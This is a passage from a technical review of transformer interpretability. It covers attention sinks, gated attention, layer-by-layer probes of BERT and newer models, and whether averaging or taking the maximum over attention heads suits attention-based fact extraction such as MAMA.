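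Findings on GPT-2 give somewhat better support to the idea that upper layers matter more for facts. Vig and Belinkov found that the five heads giving the largest share of their weight to proper nouns are all in the last three layers, while the top five for determiners (words like "the") are all in the first four. The deepest layers also link the most distant words. Many facts have names as their subjects and objects, so these findings fit Wang and colleagues' explanation better than either study they cited. But Wang and colleagues chose the last layer by testing BERT, not GPT-2, and a head that gives names a lot of weight doesn't necessarily link the right ones.

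One head in GPT-2's last layer attends from the comma in place names such as "Marietta, Georgia" to the end of "Marietta". Vig and Belinkov think this helps the model predict the state or country that comes next. This attention may well help GPT-2 supply the stored fact of where Marietta is, but searching it for words that express a relation would turn up only a comma.

### Attention sinks in later models

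Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of GPT-2's attention went to the first token of each sentence, and they excluded it before studying the rest. In some heads the share was over 97%. They thought that tokens default to the first one when nothing else in the sentence is relevant, and they called this "null attention". It is now usually called an attention sink, a term Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts that they traced the effect to softmax. A token's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when there is no good match. The first token is convenient because every later token has access to it.

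#### How GPT-2 builds its sink

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked out how this happens in the smallest GPT-2. The model adds a learned constant *b*Q, known as a bias, to every query. The score for a pair of tokens, before scaling, then has two parts:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i) \cdot k_j + b_Q \cdot k_j$$

Here *x*i is the hidden state of token *i* and *W*Q is the head's query matrix. The second part doesn't depend on *i*, so it raises or lowers the score of position *j* equally for every token that can attend to it. It is exceptionally large for the first position. GPT-2 marks each position with its own learned vector, and the first layer's feed-forward block turns the first position's vector into one with three huge values. In most later layers, the key matrices convert these values into a key that closely matches the bias.

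They confirmed this by changing one component at a time on 300 short samples of ordinary text, mathematics and code. Without any changes, tokens in the second half of a sample gave the first position 56% of their attention weight, averaged over layers 4 to 11. Erasing the first token's identity did not affect this share. Replacing its position vector with that of position 2 reduced the share to under 2%, and removing the query biases reduced it to 25%. The sink in GPT-2 therefore depends on the token's position rather than its identity.

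Other models must build their sinks differently, because many lack one or more of these components. In Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token and the length of that token's hidden state both jump at around layer 2. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) treats the long hidden state as the trigger. Sinks can also form on tokens other than the first. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that the sinks in the translation model NLLB-200 are language tags and punctuation marks. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found sinks that can move from one step to the next in LLaDA-8B, which attends in both directions like BERT but fills in its text over many steps.

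Researchers have not settled why training produces sinks so reliably. Ran-Milo and colleagues point to two possible reasons. Sinks may stop the model from mixing the tokens' information too much, and they may be unavoidable for some computations. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026), Ran-Milo argues the second point for tasks that depend on a trigger.

#### Gates give a head another way to do nothing

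If a sink lets a head do nothing, a model with a more direct way to switch a head off shouldn't need one. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, built such models. They multiply each head's mixture of values by a gate:

$$\left(\sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} v_j\right) \odot \sigma(W_g x_i)$$

The function σ turns each number in *W*g*x*i into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means that the two vectors are multiplied number by number. Where the gate is close to 0, the head adds almost nothing for token *i*, regardless of its attention weights. Qiu and colleagues trained several versions of a model with 15 billion parameters and measured how much attention went to the first token:

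| Version | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% |
| Separate gates for each head | 4.8% |
| The same gate for all heads | 30.1% |
| Gates that don't depend on the token | 36.4% |
| Gates that can't fall below 0.5 | 45.1% |

The last row is the most informative because its gate can only halve a head's output, so it can't switch the head off, and the sink is almost as strong as without a gate. This is good evidence for the no-op reading. It is stronger than Clark and colleagues' test on BERT because the researchers changed the model and the sink disappeared. The model with separate gates also predicted text slightly better than the original. Qiu and colleagues report that the Qwen3-Next models use this type of gate.

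The experiments also suggest that sinks may not need extremely large hidden states. Gating the values instead of the heads' output reduced the largest numbers in the hidden states from about 1,050 to 125, but the first token still received 30% of the attention.

Gates make attention maps look cleaner, but they don't make individual weights easier to interpret. In a gated model, a weight of 0.6 on "songwriter" may have no effect if the gate is closed. The average gate value in the best version was only 0.116.

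### What sinks do to an average over layers

A sink leaves less weight for the other tokens, and the amount differs between layers. Suppose that in layer *l* a token *i* gives the share *s*l of its weight to the sink, and that token *j* receives the share *p* of what is left. The mean over *L* layers is then:

$$\bar{\alpha}_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} (1 - s_l)\, p_{ij}^{(l)}$$

In an average over layers, each layer therefore counts in proportion to the attention that doesn't go to its sink. In one layer of Qiu and colleagues' model without gates, the first token takes 83% of the attention, so a word that receives half of the rest gets a weight of only 0.085. In a layer without a sink, a word that receives half of the attention gets 0.5. That layer has about six times as much influence on the average, even though the word's share of the attention outside the sink is the same in both.

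In GPT-2, sinks are weaker in the first three layers and in the last. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the sink takes an average of 56% of the attention in layers 4 to 11. If it took, for illustration, 10% in each of the first three layers and 30% in the last, the first three layers would supply 39% of the attention between ordinary words, although they make up only a quarter of the model. The last layer would supply 10%. A mean over all layers would therefore give extra weight to the layers where attention is often broad or depends on position.

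Something similar could explain part of Wang and colleagues' result for BERT. The layers with the best grammatical heads overlap heavily with those where [SEP] receives more than half of the attention, so the mean may contain less of these heads' patterns than expected. The last layer could then outperform the mean without any special knowledge of facts. The effect is harder to estimate for BERT than for GPT-2 because early heads in BERT often attend to [CLS], which weakens the lower layers' contribution too.

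Averaging over layers may let more triples pass MAMA's fixed threshold, but attention to [SEP] makes passing harder because it lowers the weights between words in the middle layers. A fairer comparison would remove the weights on special tokens in every layer and rescale the rest to add up to 1 before taking the mean.

In many newer models, removing one token does not filter out every attention sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examined 11 model families and found additional, weaker sinks that mostly appear in middle layers and last for a varying number of layers. Anyone who wants to filter these out has to find them layer by layer.

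GPT-2 poses another problem for MAMA, which processes one sentence at a time. In "Dylan is a songwriter", the first token belongs to "Dylan", so the subject of the triple is also the sink unless the program puts something in front of the sentence. Later words would give "Dylan" a lot of weight just because it comes first, and removing the sink would remove the subject too. Adding an extra token at the start should largely solve this, because that token would become the sink.

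## Do lower layers carry grammar and upper layers meaning and facts?

It is only partly true that lower layers carry grammar and upper layers carry meaning and facts, and this supports using the last layer less strongly than Wang and colleagues assumed. In BERT, classifiers can identify basic grammar from lower layers than they need to identify which expressions refer to the same thing, and stored facts become readable mainly in the last four layers. But information about meaning appears in most layers, and in recent models the middle layers often work better than the last one.

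Most of the evidence comes from hidden states, not attention weights. Hidden states accumulate what earlier layers added, so a layer's hidden states can contain a fact that none of its attention weights reflect.

### How a layer-by-layer probe works

Suppose researchers want to know where a 12-layer model represents parts of speech. They keep the model's parameters fixed, run labelled sentences through it, save the hidden states at every layer, and train a small classifier on each layer's states to predict the labels. If the classifier for layer 4 gets 95% of new examples right and the one for layer 12 gets 90%, parts of speech are easier to decode at layer 4. Lower layers may have computed that information, though, because residual connections carry their output up to layer 4.

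The classifier's score should also be compared with a control. "Dog" is almost always a noun, so a classifier that recognises the word will be right without using the context. One control is to train the classifier on random labels, which shows how much it can memorise. Another is to run the sentences through a copy of the model with random parameters. Only the amount by which the score exceeds the control's is evidence of something the model learned.

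### The pipeline claim of 2019

Language software traditionally worked as a pipeline that labelled parts of speech, parsed the grammar, found names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles) and finally linked expressions for the same person or thing (coreference). Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order. For each of eight labelling tasks, they gave a classifier only the hidden states of the words in question, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

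Information may be spread over several layers, so they didn't probe each layer separately. Instead they used two measures. For the first, the classifier received a weighted sum of all layers and learned the weights *s*ℓ during training. For the second, they trained a series of classifiers, giving the first one only the tokens' starting vectors (layer 0) and each later one an additional layer. The gain in F1 from adding layer ℓ is Δℓ. They summarised each measure as an average layer:

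$$\text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\ell \qquad\qquad \text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

On both measures, parts of speech came first in the 24-layer BERT-large, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base showed much the same order at similar relative depths.

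The two measures agree far less about where the information is in the model. In BERT-large, the largest gains for many tasks came in layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts that solve the easy examples. In BERT-base, for instance, 89% of part-of-speech labels were already correct at layer 0, before the model had used any context.

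Averages can also mislead. If F1 rises by 6 points at layer 2 and by 2 points at layer 10, the expected layer is 4, although F1 did not change there. And if a task draws equally on layers 0 to 24, its centre of gravity is 12, the same as for a task that depends on layer 12 alone. This matters for the more semantic tasks, such as classifying the relation between two nouns in a sentence, which is the closest of the eight to extracting a stated fact. The learned weights for this task were almost equal across layers, and its F1 kept improving through nearly all of them. So while grammar is fairly concentrated, no upper region of BERT holds the relations.

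Individual sentences often depart from the order too. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers for the lower layers labelled "toronto" as a place. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after the classifiers had identified Toronto as the one being "smoked". A step that usually comes late in the order seems to have helped correct an earlier one.

In *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) proposed a similar hierarchy, with surface features at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. They also found that BERT needs deeper layers to match a subject with its verb when the two are far apart. This task is purely grammatical, so the depth a task needs seems to depend on its difficulty as well as on whether it concerns grammar or meaning.

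Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined both studies in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022) and found the evidence for a pipeline-like separation inconclusive. Their own probe, GridLoc, also accounts for a token's position, the stage of training and the random seed. With it, they found stronger regularities than those tied to layer depth. They still think BERT's structure has a linguistic basis, but consider layers alone a poor way to describe it. The near-equal weights for relations in the 2019 study support this view.

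### Facts become readable late in BERT

Neither 2019 study tested stored facts. *BERTnesia* (Wallat, Singh and Anand, 2020) tested them in every layer of BERT-base, using the gap-filling questions that Petroni and colleagues had applied only to the final layer. BERT's output step, or decoder, works only with the final layer, so the researchers trained a separate decoder for each of the 12 layers. Each one started as a copy of BERT's own, has about 24 million parameters and learned by filling gaps in about 2 million tokens of Wikipedia text.

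The share of correct first answers rose steadily from layer to layer, and most steeply after layer 8. For about 15% of the 41 relation types in T-REx, the largest test set, the score roughly doubled at the last layer. Official languages became readable only in the last two layers. A few correct answers ranked lower at the last layer than at an earlier one. For Rocky Balboa's birthplace, the decoder for layer 10 ranked Philadelphia first, but by the last layer it had dropped to 26th. Three of the 41 relation types (about 7%) had significantly better scores at an intermediate layer than at the last.

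Wallat and colleagues also compared the last layer with all the layers together (percentages of correct first answers):

| Test set | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| T-REx (Wikidata facts of 41 types) | 29 | 34 |
| ConceptNet (general knowledge) | 15 | 21 |
| SQuAD (rewritten quiz-like questions) | 13 | 20 |
| Google-RE (births and deaths) | 10 | 15 |

They conclude that the last layer "forgets" 18% of the known facts in T-REx and about a third in the other sets. But their formula defines the right-hand column as the score of the best single layer, while their text describes it as all the correct predictions found at any layer. Only the second reading fits an average that rises with every layer. On that reading, a fact counts as known if any of 12 decoders gets it right, which gives lucky guesses 12 chances. It also wouldn't help anyone use the model, because they would have to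 know the answer to know which layer to trust. The last layer is still the best single choice on average in this experiment.

Two features of the design favour late layers. BERT is trained to fill gaps from its final hidden states, and the test uses the same task. Wallat and colleagues say this accounts for some of the last layer's success. The decoders also read the hidden state at the gap, so the scores show the layer at which the answer becomes readable there. The model may have retrieved the answer in an earlier layer, at the position of the subject, and only moved it to the gap later. Researchers can check for this by intervening on the running model, but not by decoding.

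A decoder may also supply facts itself, since it has many parameters and trains on Wikipedia. The low scores in early layers don't rule this out, because the hidden state at the gap may not yet contain enough about the subject. In that case, even a decoder that had stored the answer couldn't produce it. But 2 million tokens of text can cover only a small part of the roughly 50,000 facts in the tests, so stored facts are unlikely to explain much of the result.

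#### The last layer changes most with further training

The same researchers probed versions of BERT that had received further training on other tasks. All had about the same amount of readable knowledge up to layer 6, and then they diverged. On T-REx, probing the last layer gave 6% correct answers for a model trained to find answers in a passage, 23% for one trained to rank search results, and 29% for the original BERT.

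*BERTnesia* (Wallat, Singh and Anand, 2021), the extended version of the study, examined whether these models had simply become worse at filling gaps. This partly explains the passage model's result, because its loss (its error in predicting masked words) rose from 2.12 to 2.93. But two other models were trained further on gap-filling with new text, and their losses fell to 1.76 and 1.93. They still got only 15% and 14% of T-REx right at the last layer. Both had become better at predicting words while losing facts, which is fairly good evidence that some forgetting was real. A last layer that works well in the original BERT may therefore work badly in a version trained for something else.

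These are stored facts, while MAMA extracts facts that a sentence already states. Even if every stored fact were easiest to decode at layer 12, that layer's attention weights might not be the best for picking out the words "is" and "songwriter" in a sentence about Dylan.

### Middle layers often do better in newer models

Researchers studying more recent models have mostly asked which layer gives the most useful summary of a whole text. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer on 32 tasks, such as classifying texts, grouping them by topic and ranking them by relevance. Their models included BERT, the GPT-type model Pythia, and Mamba, which processes text without attention. An intermediate layer beat the last one in nearly every task. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

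They suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised in the training task, and that middle layers keep the useful content while discarding noise. To measure how much a layer compresses a text, they took the hidden states of all its tokens and calculated how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. With *p*i as the share for direction *i*, the entropy is:

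$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy *S* is 1.39 if four directions have equal shares, but 0.17 if one has 97% and the other three have 1% each. It drops sharply in Pythia's middle layers but stays high throughout BERT. Skean and colleagues think left-to-right training causes the drop by making the model filter out detail midway.

Attention sinks could also explain the lower entropy in the middle layers. In many GPT-type models, the first token's hidden state vector is extremely long in these layers. Unless the vectors are first rescaled to similar lengths, that token would dominate the total and lower the entropy, even if the other tokens kept all their detail. This affects the proposed explanation for the middle layers' better task scores, but not the scores themselves, which don't depend on entropy.

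#### Depth is only part of the choice

The largest recent comparison suggests that the choice of layer by itself matters less than the headline results imply. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained more than 54,000 probes on nine models from the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families. The probes had to classify texts in 24 tasks covering 31 languages. The researchers took vectors from eight points inside every layer, including the usual hidden state at the end of the layer. They also took the vector that enters the feed-forward block, after the attention heads have added their output and the model has rescaled the result. The accuracies below, in percent, are for the smallest and largest model of each family:

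| Model | Last layer, hidden state | 60% depth, hidden state | 60% depth, input to feed-forward block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 |
| Llama3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 |
| Llama3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Gemma3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 |
| Gemma3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 |

Reading the ordinary hidden state at 60% depth instead of at the last layer improved results in eight of the nine models, but only by about half a point on average. Reading the input to the feed-forward block at the same depth brought an average gain of 2.4 points. The best depth for reading that input was around 70% in Qwen3 and close to 50% in the other two model families.

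The two vectors at 60% depth are only one feed-forward block and a rescaling step apart, so they probably contain much the same information. Some of the difference in their probing scores may come from how easily a simple classifier can use each vector. Rescaling also keeps tokens with very long vectors from dominating the probe's average over the text. A higher probing score at one layer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the layer contains more information.

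An earlier result for BERT-base shows that differences between layers can depend on how researchers read them. *Don't Judge a Language Model by Its Last Layer* (Oh et al., 2022) compared sentences using the hidden state of [CLS] and measured how well the results matched human similarity ratings. Layer 4 did best, with a correlation of about 0.49, roughly 0.20 higher than the last layer. With the average of all tokens' hidden states instead, the layers hardly differed.

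All three studies test the general meaning of texts, such as topic or similarity. They are good evidence against the assumption that meaning is always clearest in the top layers, but weaker evidence about facts. A layer can clearly encode that a passage is about folk music without making Dylan's birthplace easy to decode.

### Do attention weights show the same pattern?

Chizhikova, Murzakhmetov and colleagues (2022) probed both attention weights and hidden states for relations between words in *Attention Understands Semantic Relations*. They took sentences from T-REx in which a word expresses the relation, such as "Moscow is the capital of Russia". For each triple of subject, relation word and object, they collected BERT-base's attention weights between the three items. Six directed pairs and 144 attention heads give 864 weights per triple. One simple classifier then decided whether the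 three items formed a true triple, and another chose among 95 relations, such as "capital" or "spouse".

They also ran the test on an untrained BERT:

| Task | Trained BERT | Untrained BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a true triple? (accuracy) | 90.2% | 49.8% |
| Which relation is it? (F1) | 86.3% | 1.8% |

Attention weights from an untrained BERT were useless for both tasks, so the classifiers relied on something BERT had learned. This is much better evidence that attention weights contain information about stated relations than MAMA's scores are.

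Chizhikova and colleagues compared the 12 layers by setting the weights of all but one to zero, for each layer in turn. Layers 4 and 10 stood out, and the first layers were generally more informative than the last ones. If they kept classifiers trained on all layers together, the comparison is a little unfair, because a classifier may rely on layer 4 for something that layer 12 also contains, and layer 12 would then score badly on its own. Training a new classifier for each layer would avoid the problem.

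Probes of BERT's hidden states also did slightly better in early layers, and the researchers take this as agreement between the two kinds of evidence. The agreement is weak, because every layer's hidden states reached an F1 above 99%, so layers differed by less than one percentage point. The task is also very easy with hidden states, because they contain the identity of the relation word, and a classifier needs little more than that word, such as "capital", to succeed. Attention weights reveal much less about which words are present, so they are the harder and more interesting test.

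It's also unclear whether the weights reflect meaning or grammar. Some relations have typical sentence patterns, such as "X, the capital of Y", and an attention head that tracks prepositions would help to recognise them. The classifier often confused writers, composers and screenwriters, which may be because these relations are close in meaning or because they appear in similar constructions. Chizhikova and colleagues found no attention head that specialised in a single relation, and they leave the role of syntax for further work. The distinction may not matter much for extracting facts. If grammar helps to find the relation, Wang and colleagues' reason for avoiding lower layers is much weaker.

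Despite high probing scores, the weights alone were not a good extraction tool. On raw text, where the program had to find the triples first, the best F1 was 17.6%. The shortest sentences, of up to about 10 tokens, had around 20 candidate triples and an F1 of 46%. Sentences of 20 to 40 tokens had more than 800 candidates, and F1 fell below 10%. Even an accurate classifier accepts many false triples when it has to reject hundreds for every correct one.

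Chizhikova and colleagues conclude that an extraction method shouldn't neglect any layer, and they suggest that MAMA could improve by using more than the last one. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that the last layer beat the mean of all layers. A trained classifier can give each of the 864 weights its own importance, positive or negative, and ignore the unhelpful ones, whereas a plain mean counts a useful attention head in layer 4 and a head that mostly attends to [SEP] equally.

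## What changes when several heads are reduced by mean or by maximum?

BERT-base has 12 attention heads in each layer, so each pair of tokens has 12 weights per layer. MAMA's search needs a single number per pair, so it has to combine them (head reduction). A mean favours words that get moderate weight from many heads, while a maximum favours words that get a large weight from one head. Wang and colleagues found that the mean recovered facts better. They gave opposite explanations for this in 2020 and 2022, and the study they cite for both doesn't measure the property they mention. A third option is to learn how much each head should count, which works much better for grammar than using any single head.

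### One large weight against four moderate ones

Suppose that a layer has four attention heads and that a token divides its attention among five others, A to E. Only the first head gives A a large weight, while all four give B the same moderate weight:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Head 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Head 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
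| Head 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Maximum | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |

The mean prefers B to A, by 0.30 to 0.25. The maximum prefers A, by 0.7 to 0.3, and puts B last of all five. For *H* heads, the two reductions are:

$$\bar{\alpha}_{ij} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_{ij}^{(h)} \qquad\qquad \alpha_{ij}^{\max} = \max_{h}\, \alpha_{ij}^{(h)}$$

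In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) use the same formulas to explain text classifiers and note that these formulas can lead to very different explanations.

The mean keeps the total weight that a word receives but loses how that weight was distributed across the heads. With four heads, a mean of 0.25 could come from weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, or from four weights of 0.25. The maximum keeps only the largest weight, so a maximum of 0.7 could mean that one head favours the word or that all four do. We can't tell from either number which head gave the word the most weight.

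After averaging, the word that a specialised head picks out can still have the highest weight, unless enough of the other heads favour the same different token. Suppose that one of 12 heads gives 0.9 to the right word in a 15-token sentence, and the other 11 spread their weight evenly. The right word then has a mean of 0.14, and every other token has 0.06. But if those 11 heads each give 0.2 to a comma and spread the rest evenly, the comma has a mean of 0.18 and the right word has only 0.13.

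The usual argument for the maximum is that it favours strong signals that appear in only one or a few heads and layers. *Follow-up Attention* (2022), a study of how programmers and language models read code, uses the maximum for this reason. But a single head can also rank a word first for a reason unrelated to the relation, and more heads create more chances for this to happen.

### A maximum passes the same threshold more easily

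Each row of the mean map adds up to 1, because it averages rows that each add up to 1. A row of the maximum map adds up to 1 only if all heads agree exactly. Otherwise the sum is larger, and in theory it can approach the number of heads. For any pair of tokens:

$$\bar{\alpha}_{ij} \;\le\; \alpha_{ij}^{\max} \;\le\; H\,\bar{\alpha}_{ij}$$

MAMA's threshold requires the sum of weights divided by the triple's length to exceed 0.005, so the two weights behind (Dylan, is, songwriter) must total more than 0.015. With the maximum, a single head that gives slightly more than 0.015 at either step is enough. With the mean, that head would have to give more than 0.18 if the other 11 heads gave nothing. The maximum accepts every route that the mean accepts, and others as well.

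With the mean, a route's score is the average of its scores in the separate heads, while the maximum can take the route's two steps from different heads. Suppose one head gives 0.6 from "Dylan" to "is" and 0 from "is" to "songwriter", and another gives 0 and 0.6. The route scores 0.6 in either head but 1.2 with the maximum. Combining heads this way could be useful, since BERT's best heads for subjects and for objects are different, but it could equally join two unrelated weights.

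### Is either reduction closer to what the layer does?

The mean has a better claim, because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads. Let *u* be the vector that a head can carry over from token *j*, after its value and output matrices. The heads together then add this to token *i*:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}^{(h)}\, u_j^{(h)}$$

If every head carried over the same vector from a given token, the layer's attention output would equal the number of heads, *H*, times the sum of the tokens' vectors weighted by the mean map, and the mean would describe the layer exactly. In practice the vectors differ from head to head, and both the mean and the maximum count a head that carries over almost nothing as much as one that changes the hidden state a lot. The maximum also doesn't correspond to any step of the calculation, even when the vectors are the same across heads.

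Lopardo and colleagues calculated how strongly the output of a classifier with one attention layer reacts to small changes in each input token, and found that this reaction is roughly proportional to the attention weights. As a result, the mean over heads correlates with two common gradient measures, while the maximum doesn't. They warn that this may not hold for deeper models, and BERT's last layer has 11 others below it.

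### One result with two opposite explanations

Wang and colleagues compared the mean and the maximum on the last layer of BERT-base, using the same sample and default settings as in their comparison of layers. The mean had the higher F1, though they again show the scores only in a chart. The default threshold, 0.005, had worked best with the mean.

The threshold was therefore probably too low for the maximum. By the inequality above, a score of 0.005 with the mean corresponds to anything from 0.005 to 0.06 with the maximum. The extra triples that passed may have raised recall, but any wrong ones would have lowered precision, and F1 alone doesn't show which changed. The mean may still rank triples better, which a comparison at the same number of returned triples would have tested.

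In 2020 they explained the result by saying that a token often attends intensively to several specific tokens, and that the mean is "more sensitive to such information". Two years later, in *IELM*, Wang and colleagues repeat the first half of that sentence but say that the mean is "less sensitive to such biases". The later explanation reverses the claimed effect of the mean and treats concentrated attention as a bias rather than as useful information.

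The 2022 version makes more sense if the concentration is in one head, because raising the largest of 12 weights by 0.12 raises the maximum by 0.12 but the mean by only 0.01. The 2020 version makes sense only if many heads concentrate on the same tokens, because the mean reflects that agreement and the maximum doesn't. Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether the heads in BERT's last layer agree, so the only evidence for either explanation is the score it is meant to explain.

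There is some indirect evidence that heads agree. Clark and colleagues compared the weights of every pair of heads in BERT-base and found that heads in the same layer tend to be similar. They suggest that this redundancy could come from randomly setting some attention weights to zero during training. *ProxyAttn* (2025) reports that in long texts, many heads focus on largely the same tokens, particularly in deeper layers, and that ranking tokens by their mean weight over all heads fits individual heads well, although heads differ in how concentrated their weights are. This supports using the mean to summarize which tokens matter in a long text, but it is weaker evidence about whether "Dylan" attends to the right verb in a short sentence.

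*Quantifying Cross-Attention Interaction in Transformers for Interpreting TCR-pMHC Binding* (2025) found that the maximum beat the mean on most measures in a model of how immune receptors bind to protein fragments. However, the paper combined layers instead of heads, and the scores were often close.

### What Michel and colleagues measured

Michel and colleagues, whom both texts cite for the claim about concentrated attention, studied how removing some of a model's heads affects its performance. They never measured how concentrated attention is.

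They also tested an English–French translation model. Its encoder, which reads the source text, has six layers of 16 heads. Removing these 96 heads one at a time made a statistically significant difference in only eight cases. In four of those, the translations improved, as measured by BLEU, a score of up to 100 for overlap with human translations.

Next they removed all but the best head of a layer. In BERT they could do this to any single layer without a significant loss of accuracy. The same was true of most layers in the translation model, but in the last of the layers that connect the source text to the translation, BLEU fell by 13.56 points from 36.05.

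To remove heads from the whole model at once, they multiplied each head's output by a switch ξ*h*, normally set to 1, and estimated the head's importance from how strongly the model's error *L* reacts to that switch:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

This is an average over many inputs *x*. It uses absolute values because otherwise a head that helps with some inputs and harms others would seem unimportant. Starting with the least important heads, they could remove up to 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable loss. Performance dropped sharply beyond that point. For BERT models trained on three other tasks, the limit was 50% to 60%.

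Differences in importance between heads also seem to develop during training. In a smaller German–English model, all heads mattered about equally after one or two passes through the training data. From the tenth pass onwards, Michel and colleagues could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the original BLEU score.

These results are a reason to be cautious about any reduction that treats all heads alike. A mean counts every head equally, including those the model hardly needs, and a maximum uses only the largest weight, even if it comes from one of those heads. But the results don't show that either reduction is better for extracting facts. A head can also be dispensable for the task and still reliably link verbs to their objects.

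The result for BERT's last layer is even less relevant to MAMA. Keeping only that layer's best head lowered accuracy by 0.12 percentage points. But a BERT classifier normally makes its decision from the final hidden state of [CLS], which last-layer attention from every other token can't affect. The experiment therefore couldn't have shown whether the last-layer weight from "Dylan" to "is", the kind MAMA uses, matters. So the small drop isn't good evidence that the other 11 heads only add noise to the mean.

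### Are concentrated heads the important ones?

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) would have been a better source, because it measured how concentrated each head's attention is. It defined a head's confidence as the largest weight the head gives from each token, leaving out the end-of-sentence symbol, averaged over many sentences. It also estimated how much each head contributes to a translation model's output by tracing the output back through the network. The two measures agreed reasonably well, so concentrated heads tended to be the important ones.

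This seems to favour the maximum, which gives concentrated heads more influence. But the most confident heads were largely those that attend to the next or previous word, and their average largest weight was above 0.8. A maximum over heads that include one of these would mostly show which words are neighbours. In "Dylan is a songwriter", it would link "Dylan" to "is" only because they are adjacent. The heads in BERT-base that mainly attend to a neighbouring word are all in layers 1 to 8, so this problem is worse for a maximum over the whole model than over the last layer.

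The main exception in the translation model was the most important head in the first layer, which points to the rarest words in a sentence but has low confidence, so a maximum could easily miss it. Voita and colleagues criticise earlier studies for using the mean or the maximum, because neither accounts for how important each head is. They could remove 38 of the 48 encoder heads of an English–Russian model with a loss of only 0.15 BLEU. This is a much larger share than in Michel and colleagues' translation model, probably because Voita and colleagues continued to train the encoder while removing its heads.

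Another approach is to weight heads by how focused they are. *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (2025) did this on five text classification tasks, and accuracy was 2.3 to 4.7 points higher than with a plain mean. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers a possible reason. In its simplified mathematical model of attention, heads that aren't focused on the relevant token must put their weight on irrelevant ones, which makes the combined map noisy. In BERT, however, weighting by focus would also give more weight to heads that put nearly all their attention on [SEP], unless the calculation leaves [SEP] out.

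### Learning how much each head should count

Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to combine all 144 heads of BERT-base. Its task was to find the word on which another word depends grammatically, such as "cat" for "the" in "the cat". For a word *j*, the probability that it depends on word *i* is:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\,\alpha_{ij}^{k} + u_k\,\alpha_{ji}^{k}\right)$$

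*k* indexes the heads, and *w* and *u* are the learned weights for attention from *i* to *j* and from *j* to *i*. The classifier learns only 288 weights. If they were all equal and positive, it would rank words by the mean over all heads and both directions. Unlike a mean, it can give a head zero or negative weight, for instance to cancel a preference for neighbouring words.

A second version also receives word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the two words' meanings and uses. It can therefore rely on different heads for different words. For "the" and "cat", it should favour the head in layer 8 that links articles to nouns. The scores below give the percentage of words for which each method found the right answer:

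| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Always choose the next word | 26 |
| Best single head | 34.5 |
| Learned weights, attention only | 61 |
| Learned weights, attention and word vectors | 77 |
| Word vectors and distances, no attention | 58 |
| Attention from a largely untrained BERT, with word vectors | 30 |

The rise from 34.5 to 77 overstates what combining heads achieves, because the last 16 points depend on the word vectors. With attention alone, the score is 61, which is much better than the best single head but only slightly better than a network that uses word vectors and distances without attention. The largely untrained BERT scores 30 in this design, so the word vectors don't produce the 77 by themselves. Clark and colleagues don't report a score for equal weights, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from learning the weights and how much from using all the heads.

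The attention-only version keeps one fixed weight per head, so it can't give a head more weight for verbs than for articles. The improvement from 61 to 77 suggests that this limitation matters a lot. Learned weights are also specific to their task, so a head that is useful for grammar may need a different weight in a search for facts. The classifiers that Chizhikova and colleagues trained on attention weights come closer to the goal of finding facts, but they were much better at recognising triples than at finding them in raw text.

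MAMA was meant to work without labelled examples, but Wang and colleagues used known facts to choose their settings. They could have used some of those facts to fit 12 weights, one for each head in the last layer, and the rest to check for overfitting.

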